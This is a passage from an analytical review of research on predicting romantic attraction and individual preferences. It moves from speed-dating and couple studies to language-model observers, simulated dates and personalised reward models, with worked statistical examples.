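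Researchers compared several ways of scoring a partner on 16 characteristics, including age, kindness, religiosity and ambition. In one, each person has an ideal amount of each characteristic, and the score depends on the partner's total distance from those ideals. If Ann's ideal level of ambition is 7, a man at 9 is as far off as a man at 5. In another, more of a characteristic is always better, and each is weighted by how important the person says it is. A third uses minimum or maximum acceptable levels.

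In the first sample, of about 520 couples, random pairing would be expected to recreate only one couple. The distance model recreated 41% of the couples, compared with 6% for the weighted sum and 10% for the best model based on acceptable levels. In a second sample, of 295 younger couples, the best distance model recreated 27%. General appeal alone does not easily explain the distance model's success, because a model in which everyone pursues more of the good traits did much worse.

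Recreating a couple is in some ways easier than predicting attraction. The first sample covered a wide range of ages, so the simulation could rule out many potential partners by age. When the researchers put younger couples one at a time into samples drawn mostly from the older group, the simulation recreated 55% of them, up from 27%. They attribute the 27% figure mainly to how similar in age the younger people were. The participants also came from all over the United States, so they could never have met most of the alternative partners.

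People may also have formed their ideals after they met their partners. Half of the couples in the first sample had been together for at least 28 years. A woman who has lived with Ben that long may describe her ideal partner with Ben in mind, and the program would then find him easily. Conroy-Beam and colleagues tried to adjust for this using another study's estimates of how ideals change, but the adjustment made little difference to most models. They agree that the best evidence would come from ideals that people state before they meet their partners.

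Conroy-Beam's other results do not settle this question. People in the couples that the simulation recreated reported happier relationships, and in Inverse's *Future Love* he suggests that the method could eventually help recommend partners. But happy people may also see their partners as closer to their ideals. *Modeling mate choice in a small-scale society* found similar accuracy in Conambo, a community small enough that people could rank all the adults of the opposite sex as possible spouses, which removes the problem of distant strangers. However, people ranked particular individuals, so the rankings could already reflect their feelings about those individuals, and they do not test whether the traits people say they want predict those feelings.

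Participants in the 43-country study rated how desirable each trait was, and someone who wants a moderately ambitious partner cannot easily express that on such a scale. But when Brandner and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary partners, the weighted sum predicted their choices best. Researchers should test the argument about measurement directly by recording people's ideal amounts of each trait before a speed-dating event and checking whether distance from those amounts predicts pair-specific liking.

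### Filters

Ann may refuse to date anyone who is over 45, belongs to another religion or doesn't want children. These filters can predict very accurately whom she will turn down. But if 50 men pass them all, knowing that they all want children cannot help an assistant predict which of them she will like.

People also filter by choosing where to meet others. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson describe a study of commercial speed-dating by Kurzban and Weeden, in which some events advertised an age range or were for Black or Jewish daters. People's preferences for these characteristics matched the crowd at the event they chose, but this was not true of their preferences for education and income, which the events did not advertise. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists rewired people’s romantic “type” using a made-up trait*, reports an experiment in which giving people a new ideal influenced the settings in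 which they looked for partners, which suggests that preferences can affect where people look.

An assistant should be careful about treating every stated limit as a filter. Conroy-Beam and colleagues considered applying people's stated limits strictly. In one case, this would have left only about 1% of possible partners acceptable, and most people with none. Since everyone in the sample had a partner, many must have chosen someone outside their stated limits. A filter that is too strict is also hard to notice, because the user never meets the people it wrongly excludes.

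After the real filters, the assistant still has to rank the 50 men. Suppose it picks the one who best fits Ann's distinctive ideals, and this fit correlates with her liking at 0.10, the cautious guess from the 43-country study. On average, she would like him about 0.2 standard deviations more than a man picked at random from the 50, while she would like her favorite of the 50 about 2.2 standard deviations more.

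## What can be predicted once two people have interacted

If Ann spends an evening with a few of those 50 men, her assistant can use new data, such as which of them made her laugh, how long they talked and whom she wants to see again. No questionnaire could have recorded these facts beforehand, because they did not exist yet. Some relationship scientists think that most of what makes two people suit each other arises only when they interact. If so, longer questionnaires won't help dating companies much, but forecasts should improve once two people have met.

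### Mate evaluation theory

*Mate Evaluation Theory* (Eastwick, Finkel and Joel, 2023) sets out the fullest version of this view. In one example, Patty hears Tomás tell a funny story and likes him more for it. People in her culture generally like funny people, which adds to Tomás's target effect. Patty is also cheerful and takes most things well, which adds to her rater effect. She particularly wants a funny partner, and the story contains jokes about a class she and Tomás took together. Both add to the pair-specific effect, but only her preference for a funny partner would also make her like another funny man.

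The theory calls these four sources of liking "lenses". Patty's wish for a funny partner belongs to the feature lens, which covers reactions she would have to anyone with the same feature. The jokes belong to the target-specific lens, which covers reactions tied to Tomás alone. The theory's main claims are that most of the pair-specific effect comes from the target-specific lens, and that as people get to know each other, they rely more on that lens and less on widely shared opinions.

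The evidence for the first claim is that feature effects have been small wherever researchers have looked. Combinations of the two people's traits explained none of the pair-specific desire in the speed-dating study and about 2% of the variance in satisfaction among established couples. Eastwick and colleagues also found that differences in how much various traits appealed to each speed-dater together explained about 3% of the variance in desire. They allow that all feature effects together might explain as much as 10% of the stable variance, but pair-specific effects are much larger than that, so they attribute the rest to the target-specific lens.

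This is an argument by elimination, so the remainder also includes every feature that nobody measured. Ann may always be attracted to a certain way of speaking, whichever man it comes from, but a study without recordings would not detect it. Pair-specific effects accounted for about a third of the variance after four-minute dates, when the two people had hardly any shared history. The theory attributes this to Patty's reaction to the particular way Tomás does something. That reaction could be specific to him and still be predictable, in principle, from knowledge of her and a good enough recording of him. Eastwick agrees on his website that researchers need new kinds of studies to separate the two sources.

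### Whether compatibility is made or discovered

In *An Excerpt from Bonded by Evolution*, from his 2026 book, Eastwick describes each couple as a tiny culture with its own customs. One couple he knew read each other any messages from their exes. Their relationship had begun while both were still getting over someone, and the custom built trust, though it might have made another couple more anxious. Eastwick argues that nobody can tell what kind of relationship two people will build until they have started. He does expect some consistency, since someone who supports one partner well will probably support the next reasonably well too.

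Eastwick's account in the chapter "Relationships as Creative Chaos" is closer to what *Mate Evaluation Theory* calls path dependence than to chaos in the mathematical sense. Path dependence means that each experience changes what the two people do next. In a chaotic process, the starting point determines everything that follows, but tiny differences at the start grow until forecasts fail. If relationships were chaotic in this sense, the facts that decide how Ann and X get on would exist before they met, but nobody could measure them precisely enough to predict the outcome.

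In a simple model of path dependence, Ann and X draw a ball from a bag before each evening together. The bag starts with one white ball and one black ball, and a white ball means the evening goes well. They put the ball back with another of the same colour, so each good evening makes the next more likely to be good. Over many evenings, the share of good ones settles down, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Every couple starts with the same bag, so no fact about Ann and X could predict where their share will settle. But after n evenings, the results so far explain n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is a third after one evening, half after two and 83% after ten.

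Suppose instead that each couple has a fixed chance of a good evening, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and that one evening has no effect on the next. Every pattern of good and bad evenings is then as likely as before. Someone who only watched couples could therefore never tell whether the couples had created their compatibility or discovered it.

Researchers could test this by tossing a coin to decide whether each couple's first evening is enjoyable or awkward. If couples behaved like the bags, those with an enjoyable first evening would go on to have good evenings two thirds of the time, and the others one third of the time. If their chances were fixed, both groups would average one half. A lasting difference between the two groups would show that the couples had at least partly created their compatibility.

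### What would refute the theory

Eastwick and colleagues say they would revise their proportions if much larger datasets showed that features explain more of the pair-specific effect than expected, but not all of it. If features explained essentially all of it, they would abandon the distinction between the two lenses. Their second claim would be wrong if widely shared opinions mattered as much in established relationships as at first meeting.

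They also propose a direct test. Suppose Patty says she likes Tomás because he helps her train for a marathon. Researchers could ask how much she would like him with and without this help, then ask the same about other men she knows. If the help improved her opinion of every man about equally, it would be working through the feature lens. The theory predicts that it would improve her opinion of Tomás much more than her opinion of the others.

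Some of the evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. Eastwick and colleagues report that people's self-descriptions predicted 20% to 25% of the variance in how much speed-daters desired them, but only 2% to 5% of the variance in how satisfied an established partner was. However, the first figure is a share of the target effect, which accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in desire. Self-descriptions therefore predicted about 5% of all the variance in desire, much the same as for established partners' satisfaction.

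Other evidence does suggest that agreement falls, including the study of classmates and acquaintances described earlier. In another study, former crushes and partners of the same person rated how desirable that person was, and target effects, which reflect the opinion raters share, made up less than 10% of the variance. But the researchers who proposed the theory note that a falling percentage could mislead, because it also falls when pair-specific differences grow and shared opinions stay just as strong.

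### The weeks after a first date

A first meeting produces some useful information. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* combined three speed-dating studies, two with students and one at a comic convention in Toronto. The 559 participants went on more than 6,600 dates and rated their desire after each one. When both people said yes, the researchers sent them surveys over the next one to four months and received more than 6,100 reports.

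The table shows, as odds ratios, how three parts of the first impression predicted what a participant later did or felt. A value of 1 means no association, and values above 1 mean that more desire went with higher odds of the outcome.

| Later outcome | Date's general popularity (target effect) | Participant's particular desire for the date | Date's particular desire for the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
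| Participant made the first contact | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| The two met or corresponded | 1.15 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Participant was romantically interested | 2.45 | 1.75 | 1.24 |

The popularity of the person a participant dated was the best predictor of whether the participant later felt interested in them. Each person's particular desire for the other mattered more for whether they met or corresponded, which takes two people. An assistant that asked both people how the date went could therefore learn something it couldn't infer from either person's popularity.

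Popularity and particular desire predicted the outcomes only weakly. Averaged over all the outcomes, the correlation was 0.22 for popularity and 0.15 for particular desire, or about 5% and 2% of the variance. These figures are probably too low for dates in general, because *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* followed up only pairs in which both people had said yes. This excluded most of the pairs in which someone felt little desire.

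The way two people talk to each other may also help predict whether they will want to meet again. Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues (2011), in *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability*, measured how similarly two people used function words, such as pronouns and articles, in transcripts of 40 speed dates. Both people wanted further contact after 33.3% of the dates with above-average matching and 9.1% of the others. These percentages fit 6 dates out of 18 and 2 out of 22, so the difference would nearly have vanished if two of the six successful dates had fallen in the other group.

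They also studied the instant messages of 86 couples. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with closely matched language were still together, compared with 53.5% of the rest. The difference is sizeable, but it would not help anyone guess which couples would split up. Predicting a break-up for only the couples with poorly matched language would have been right for 53 of the 86 couples, fewer than the 56 for whom it would have been right to predict that they would stay together.

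### Seven months of possible partners

Many relationships begin with weeks or months of acquaintance rather than a formal date. *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2023) examines this stage using the study of 208 single students mentioned earlier. Every three weeks, the students named the two people they would most like to form a relationship with, and they kept reporting on everyone they had named. They gave 7,179 reports on 1,065 possible partners and went on to date 112 of them.

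Students' interest in a person fell by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale in the three weeks after they first named that person. It averaged 5.19 in the first report on a person and 3.36 in the last.

The researchers used random forests to predict this interest from 159 measures of the student and the student's 30 ratings of each possible partner, such as how attractive or dependable that person seemed. On average across several methods, the student's own traits explained about 7% of the variance in initial and peak interest, and the ratings of the partner explained about 31%. Using both together explained only about three percentage points more than the ratings alone, and none of these gains was statistically significant. The gain should have been larger if certain kinds of students had reliably fallen for certain kinds of people. The researchers also tested whether students were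 more interested in people who matched the ideals they had stated beforehand, and found no such effect.

The students rated the person and reported their initial interest at the same time, so the 31% is mostly not a forecast. When the forests used the same early ratings to predict the interest students expressed in their final report, they never explained more than 10% of the variance and sometimes did worse than guessing the average. Initial interest alone would have explained about 7%. The forests explained at most 2.4% of the variance in how fast interest rose or fell.

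According to a university press release by Nikos-Rose, independent ratings of the possible partners' looks also did not predict which of them the students strongly desired. Eastwick concludes that young people at this stage are looking for someone compatible instead of competing for the most attractive partner. The result fits his theory, but the students chose whom to report on, so they may already have left out most of the people they found unattractive. The remaining differences in looks could then matter little.

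### Established couples

In 2020 Joel and many colleagues pooled 43 datasets on more than 11,000 couples and used the same kind of random forests to predict people's satisfaction with their relationships. The table compares the results with those for possible partners, as Eastwick and colleagues report them. The first two rows use the same method for both groups. This method gives higher figures for the students than the averages above.

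| What the forests predicted, and from what | Possible partners | Established couples |
|---|---|---|
| Present feelings, from the person's own traits | 17% | 19% |
| Present feelings, from ratings of the partner or relationship | 37% | 45% |
| Later feelings | At most 10% | 10% to 20% |
| Change in feelings | At most 2.4% | At most 5% |

People's descriptions of their relationship predicted their satisfaction much better than their personalities did. Once the random forest models included these descriptions, people's own traits added only about 1% to the variance explained. What partners said about themselves predicted 5% of the variance in people's satisfaction and 4% of the variance in their commitment. An assistant trying to find out whether someone is happy with a partner should therefore ask that person about the relationship rather than study the partner's personality.

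But her description of the relationship partly restates her satisfaction. People who trust their partners and rarely argue with them are usually satisfied, and some researchers treat trust as an outcome itself. Later feelings are a better test of prediction, and researchers in the couple studies measured them an average of about 14 months after the first survey. Couples were more predictable than possible partners, probably in large part because happy couples tend to stay happy. The forests could hardly predict which couples would become more or less happy.

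Some of this failure may be due to noise. If satisfaction is equally spread out at both times, the reliability of the change between them is:

reliability of change = (reliability of one measurement − correlation between the two) / (1 − correlation between the two)

Suppose each measurement of satisfaction has a reliability of 0.8, and answers a year apart correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the change is then (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 33%, so even a perfect predictor could explain only that share of the variance in measured change. Explaining 5% is therefore better than it first appears, but it still leaves most of the real change unpredicted. Some of that change may depend on events after the first survey, such as illness or a new job.

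### Language models as observers

A language model can read the whole conversation instead of someone's summary of it. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 transcripts, each about 864 words long, of 964 of the four-minute speed dates students went on in 2007. The model estimated how much the two people liked each other and how likely they were to say yes. Its estimates correlated at 0.12 to 0.23 with measures of how well the date had gone.

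The model predicted which pairs would exchange contact details about as well as human judges did, and its predictions added information beyond the daters' own. Its ratings agreed with those of human observers at 0.21 to 0.35, more closely than they matched the outcomes. Both sets of ratings may simply reflect the same ideas of what a good date sounds like.

These correlations explain about 1% to 5% of the variance. They come from a 2023 model that had no access to voices, faces or pauses, and today's models are far more capable. The outcomes also mixed general popularity with one person's particular liking for another, so the model could have done better than chance just by identifying who was charming.

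In a more recent experiment, reported in *Enhancing Impression Change Prediction in Speed Dating Simulations Based on Speakers' Personalities*, Matsuo, Ishii and colleagues (2025) had ten people in Japan watch their own 15-minute dates and record every moment when their feelings about the other person changed. The researchers then trained a small language model to recognise the remarks that had improved someone's feelings. The model was right 57% of the time when given only the remark, 51% when also given the preceding conversation, and 69% when given both people's personalities as well.

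This seems to show that the same remark works on some people and not on others, but the model may have learned whose feelings improved easily, which is closer to a rater effect. The ten raters had about five dates each, and the researchers held out only one pair at a time for testing, so the training data usually included the same rater's other dates.

The test was also much easier than real use would be, because about half of the remarks in it had improved someone's feelings, compared with only 287 of 15,226 in the full conversations. At the error rates Matsuo and colleagues report, only about 3% of the remarks the model picked out in a full conversation would have improved someone's feelings.

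Other new tests involve no meeting. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had several models rate 12 invented students from profiles written to be attractive, unattractive or mixed. The ratings can show whether the models can predict what people generally like, but not whether they can predict who will like whom.

### Simulated dates

If a conversation reveals something that profiles don't, a company might try to simulate it before two people meet. *Love First, Know Later*, described earlier, takes this approach. Language models generate a date between two people, and another model rates how well it went. The researchers tested the system on speed dates held between 2002 and 2004.

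The researchers scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair who matched gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair who didn't. Guessing gives 0.50. The simulated dates scored 0.60, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.61 using the original profile data. When the researchers also used the simulated daters' own ratings of the date, the AUC fell to 0.57.

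*Love First, Know Later* says that the simulations beat the other methods, and they did on a second measure, F1, by 0.67 to 0.66. F1 combines the share of real matches that a method finds with the share of its predicted matches that are real. If half of the test pairs were matches, calling every pair a match would also score 0.67. The outcome was again a mutual yes, so neither score shows that the system found anything beyond how popular and how choosy each person was.

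The researchers used fairly small models, and better ones may do better. The paper offers a theorem to support this hope. Let ε be the largest difference between how likely the simulated person is to do something in some situation and how likely the real person is to do it. Let δ be a limit on how unpredictable people are at the critical moments of a relationship. The theorem says:

error in predicted compatibility ≤ aε + bδ

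where a and b are constants. As ε and δ approach zero, the predictions become perfect. In other words, if the simulated Ann and X behave exactly as the real ones would, the simulated relationship will go as the real one would.

To make ε small, the model must already be able to predict how Ann would respond to X in every situation. The speed-dating studies call that ability into question, and language models still imitate particular people imperfectly. Two women with identical profiles may respond to X differently, and a model that has only the profiles must predict the same behaviour for both. The paper suggests improving each simulated person with feedback from the user, but the most informative feedback would come from real dates.

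δ can be small only if people act predictably at the moments that matter most, and according to path-dependent accounts of relationships, they don't. The proof also has no term for errors in the simulated circumstances, such as which partner gets a job offer abroad and when. In a path-dependent relationship, one such error could change the rest of its course.

The proof assumes that the observing model would rate a couple's compatibility correctly if shown their real interaction, so even a perfect simulation would be only as useful as that model's judgment. A perfect simulation of a speed date would be equivalent to a real transcript, and GPT-4's ratings of real transcripts correlated with the outcomes at no more than 0.23. A better model might predict the outcomes more accurately from the same transcripts, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

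A way of pairing everyone up is stable if no two people would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. There can be more than one stable pairing. If Ann prefers X and Cat prefers Y, while X prefers Cat and Y prefers Ann, both ways of pairing them are stable. The theorem's further claim, that the system would find the one stable pairing, holds if each pair has a single compatibility score that both people go by. But then liking would always be mutual, and speed-daters' particular desire for each other correlated at only 0.14.

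The paper's second experiment, on divorce, used a survey in which 170 people, some married and some already divorced, answered 54 questions about trust, arguments and shared values in their marriage. The system turned the answers into a simulated husband and wife, put them through three crises and rated how likely they were to divorce. Its AUC was 0.92. Logistic regression on the answers alone scored 1.00, separating the two groups perfectly.

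Such high scores are possible because the divorced people were describing marriages that had already failed. Many of the answers also correlate with each other at more than 0.9, so the 54 questions measure little more than whether the marriage was good or bad. The model that produced the final rating was given all 54 answers as well as the simulated crises, so it could have reached its score without the simulation. To test whether divorce can be predicted in advance, researchers would need to survey couples while they are still together, record forecasts made with and without the simulated crises, and wait to see who separates.

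## Learning one person's taste from their past choices

A recommender can start from a person's past choices, whereas questionnaires, profiles and simulated dates all start from a description of the person. To predict a choice between two options the person has never seen, a system has to infer what they liked about the options they chose before.

### Features and weights

Most systems describe every option with a list of numbers, its features, and every person with a matching list of weights. Suppose an assistant has drafted two answers to a question from Ann and must send one of them. Each draft has a score for detail and a score for warmth. Ann has a weight for each feature, which is positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. Her predicted liking for a draft is then:

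liking = (her weight for detail × the draft's detail) + (her weight for warmth × the draft's warmth)

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the same thing for any number of features:

r(h, x, y) = φ(x, y) · w(h)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, φ is the list of features and w(h) is the list of person h's weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

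P(h prefers y to y′) = σ(r(h, x, y) − r(h, x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The system learns the features from data, so nobody has to pick them by hand. It trains on many people's choices, labelled by who made them, and adjusts the features and weights together to make those choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only her weights to her choices. "Detail" and "warmth" are example names, and a learned feature may not correspond to any ordinary word.

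A standard reward model gives everyone the same weights, so it learns only the target effect. If w̄ is the average person's weights and φ̄ is the average option's features, what it misses is:

pair-specific effect = (w(h) − w̄) · (φ − φ̄)

All the personalisation therefore comes from the differences between Ann's weights and the average. The formula cannot represent a reaction that Ann has to one option but not to others with the same features.

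Whether personal weights help depends on why people disagree. Barreto and colleagues imagine two answers, one of which 51% of people prefer. A model that always picks the popular answer disappoints the other 49%. If each person has a firm preference, a model that knows the person could be right every time. But if each person would pick the popular answer 51% of the time, knowing the person would not help. With one choice per person, the data would look the same in both cases.

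### How slowly the uncertainty shrinks

Suppose Ann compares eight pairs of drafts. In four pairs, one draft scores one point higher on detail and the drafts are otherwise equal. She picks the more detailed draft three times. In the other four, one draft scores one point higher on warmth, and she picks the warmer draft twice. The weights that best fit these choices are the logarithms of the odds, which are ln(3/1) = 1.10 for detail and ln(2/2) = 0 for warmth.

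If Ann picks the draft with more of a feature in a share p of n comparisons, the uncertainty in her weight for that feature is roughly:

standard error = 1/√(n × p × (1 − p))

This is 1.15 for detail and 1 for warmth. Her weight for detail could plausibly be between −1.2 and 3.4, so she may not like detail at all.

The assistant now has two drafts, one detailed but plain and the other brief but warm. The best estimate of the probability that Ann will pick the detailed one is 75%. The table shows how uncertain this estimate is, and how the uncertainty would shrink if she kept choosing in the same proportions.

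| Comparisons | Estimated probability | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 13% to 98% |
| 32 | 75% | 40% to 93% |
| 128 | 75% | 59% to 86% |

Halving the standard errors takes four times as many comparisons. Even 32 comparisons are too few to rule out that Ann would pick the other draft more often. This example has only two features, while Barreto and colleagues used 32 features in several of their tests.

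Other people's choices can make up for some of the missing data. Suppose people's weights for detail average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The system should combine this average with the estimate from Ann's own choices, each in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The population's precision is 4, and the estimate of 1.10 from Ann's four choices has a precision of 0.75, so the best estimate of her weight is (4 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.10)/4.75 = 0.34. This is only 16% of the way from the population average to the weight her choices suggest, so a well-designed system treats a new user almost as if she were average.

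### Borrowing from other users

Recent methods differ mainly in how they use other people's choices. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's average error in its training data can be from its average error across all users. If m people each make n choices, the main term in this limit is proportional to:

√((variance within people/n + variance between people)/m)

Collecting more choices from the same people reduces only the first part. If the two variances are equal, the main term is about seven times smaller when 1,000 choices come from 1,000 people than when they come from ten. A company that relies on a few busy annotators may therefore misjudge how well its model works for everyone else. But a single choice reveals very little about the person who made it, so some users still have to make many choices.

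Barreto and colleagues tested their model mostly on artificial users. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and assigned each user a like or dislike for each property. Given ten choices from a user who was not in the training data, the model predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. These users never contradict themselves, so a perfect predictor would score 100%, and none of the model's errors come from noise in the choices. Real people do contradict themselves, so 70% might be close to the highest possible score for them.

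The experiment also showed that the features have to be learned from data that record who chose what. When the researchers kept a standard reward model's features and refitted only the weights for each user, the model did no better than without personalisation. Features that matter to people in opposite ways tend to cancel out when a model learns from everyone's choices together. Two general language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when their prompts included the user's ten choices.

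Collaborative methods look for people with similar taste. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a network that links each user to the answers they preferred and rejected. Information passes along these links, so Ann's choices can help predict Ben's even if they never judged the same answers, as long as other people's choices connect them. For a new user, the system averages the profiles of existing users, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the new user's.

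This method did better than earlier personalised models when each user had made only about 8 or 16 choices. But the 10,000 users were artificial and fell into two or four groups, each of which cared about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Identifying a user's group was therefore enough to determine their taste completely. Real people with similar taste may still disagree in ways that no grouping explains.

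### Keeping track of what the system doesn't know

The assistant in the example should be less confident in its 75% after eight choices than after 800. Variational methods represent this uncertainty by giving each user a range of possible positions in a space of tastes instead of a single point. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, VRF. It makes a rough estimate of the user's position from each choice and combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It then compares the result with a shared set of preference styles and models the user's preferences as a mixture of the closest styles.

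When the likely difference between two answers is uncertain, VRF also moves its forecast towards 50%:

P = σ(μ/√(1 + πs²/8))

Here μ is the expected difference in liking and s² is its variance. For Ann's two drafts, μ is 1.10 and s² is about 2.33, so the forecast falls from 75% to 69%.

VRF only partly measures the uncertainty in its estimate of a user's taste. The s² in its formula is the disagreement between the styles in the user's mixture, so a user known to be an even mix of two styles gets the same cautious forecast as one who might be either. The rule for combining estimates has a similar weakness, because the combined variance doesn't depend on whether the estimates agree. Two estimates at positions 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1, give a combined position of 2 with a variance of 0.5. Two estimates at position 2 with the same variances give the same result.

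Lee and colleagues compared VRF with other methods on PersonalLLM, whose artificial users are mixtures of existing reward models, and on PRISM, which contains real people's choices between chatbot answers. The table includes three of the other personalised methods. VPL is an earlier variational method, PAL mixes shared prototypes of taste, and LoRe uses the same design of features and weights as Barreto and colleagues' method.

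| Model | PersonalLLM, most diverse version (artificial users) | PRISM (real people) |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

VRF removed about half of the shared model's errors on the artificial users but gained only 1.7 percentage points on real people. LoRe did no better on real people than a model that ignored who they were. PRISM averages only 5.7 conversations per person, so we would expect small gains based on the worked example. Without a retest, the results don't show that 60% is near the limit.

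Tracking uncertainty had a larger effect on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a prediction is right. On PRISM, the average gap between the two was 8.4 percentage points for the shared model and 2.7 for VRF. This makes VRF's forecasts more useful to an assistant that has to decide whether to ask Ann or go ahead. Better calibration alone doesn't show that VRF has learned more about individuals, because a company could also reduce the shared model's overconfidence by moving all its forecasts towards 50%.

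### When personalisation has something to gain

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets and explains why the gains from personalisation vary so much. It defines the room for personalisation as the gap between how well one model for everyone can predict people's choices and how consistently people choose. This is roughly the gap between the average-answer baseline and the noise ceiling.

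Only one of the datasets had real users, five people who had each compared many summaries of Reddit posts. The majority verdict matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and personalised methods hardly improved on the shared model. If the ceiling for these people were 90%, a personalised method could beat the majority verdict by only three to nine points. The real ceiling is unknown because nobody had asked them the same questions twice.

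In another dataset, the designers gave artificial users opposite preferences, such as for simple or expert explanations. The majority's choice matched each user's choice only 51% to 59% of the time. Personalisation helped most on this dataset, and the accuracy of different methods varied by up to 36%. Training a separate model for each user worked well, and the best method that also learned from other users improved on this by up to 6%. However, these users had supplied far more choices than most real customers would. For new artificial users, one method came close to the accuracy of a model trained on a user's full data with only 30 to 300 choices per user.

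A model can also have good average accuracy but fail completely for some people. One of the eight artificial users in the third dataset agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model did badly for this user, while a separate model learned the user's preferences. However, on the two artificial datasets, training a model on one user's preferences lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

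### Predicting named individuals

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the judgements of real individuals. Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each person judged 100 pairs per task and could prefer either answer or neither. The models received up to eight of a person's judgements, sometimes with the person's spoken explanations or a record of their mouse movements and clicks, and predicted 60 others. The table shows how often each kind of prediction matched the person's judgement, on pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed.

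| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The most common judgement overall | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| The person's own most common judgement | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| Language models with the person's earlier judgements | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The majority of three annotators | 79.8% | 76.7% |

The last row uses the majority judgement of three annotators, including the person whose judgement is the target. He and colleagues call it an oracle because it uses human judgements that the language models did not have. If all three annotators judged at random, the majority would match any one of them 71% of the time on the pairs where a majority existed. The published figures imply that another annotator would have matched the person about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. The language models therefore did about as well as another annotator on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness.

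The models did learn something about individuals. They were right 2.8 percentage points more often on harmlessness and 4.4 points more often on helpfulness when the examples came from the person whose choices they were predicting instead of another annotator. He and colleagues also point out that the models were right in 37% and 36% of cases where someone disagreed with the majority, while always predicting the majority's choice would have been right in none. This is weaker evidence, because random guessing among three options would be right in 33%.

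The figures in the table are averages over 64 combinations of model, examples and extra data. He and colleagues recommend using eight judgements with spoken explanations, a setup that predicted correctly 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Explanations helped even though people often misstate why they made a choice, perhaps because they still mention what they generally value. Records of mouse movements and clicks tended to make the predictions worse.

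At least some of the remaining error came from the models. Without examples, they called at most 4% of pairs a tie, while people called 44% a tie on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness. Examples narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Nobody repeated the judgements, so we can't tell from this study how much of the rest was noise.

### An oracle that knows the criteria

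Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found a larger gap between judging with and without information about the user. Their benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet these criteria and one to avoid them. Without any information about the user, the best models picked the answer written to meet the criteria 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, and many others scored in the 60s. When Gemini 3 Flash had the criteria, it picked that answer 98% to 99% of the time.

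Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. The gap does show that general ideas of a good answer are not enough to identify the one that meets a particular user's criteria. But the users never chose between these answers, and a real user might like an answer that ignored her criteria. The label "preferred" comes from the same criteria that the oracle received, so the oracle's near-perfect score shows that a model can apply those criteria, not that people's choices are nearly free of noise.

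The gap also doesn't show how much a system could learn from a user's past. Adding a user's earlier questions to the prompt generally made the models do worse. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, the models recovered the loss and often did slightly better than with no history. Some criteria may apply only to the current question, and for those, asking the user would work better than studying her history.

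Even the 70% to 75% accuracy that models reach without knowing the user is partly due to how the benchmark was made. Human raters scored the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for general helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the preferred ones. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length, were right up to 65% of the time.

### Judging answers on someone else's behalf

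In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used human judges and real people's conversations with chatbots to study personalised answers. Language models answered the same question twice, once generically and once using facts about the user that the judges had considered relevant. The judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them, and the best general language model reached about 0.37.

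The three judges read other people's conversations and had to guess what those users would like. Their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. If this disagreement is all noise, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.59, so a model's correlation with that average could reach at most about 0.77. A model that scores 0.3 is well below that, so the models could have predicted the judges better. Neither 0.3 nor 0.77 is a limit on predicting the users' own preferences, because the users never rated the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person receiving a personalised answer should ideally judge it.

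The most useful study would collect enough choices from each person to fit their weights, then have them choose between the same answers on two occasions. Researchers could then compare a personalised model with both the shared model and the ceiling. None of these benchmarks has all the data needed for that comparison, so they can't show how much of a person's taste is impossible to predict.

### Why partners are harder to learn

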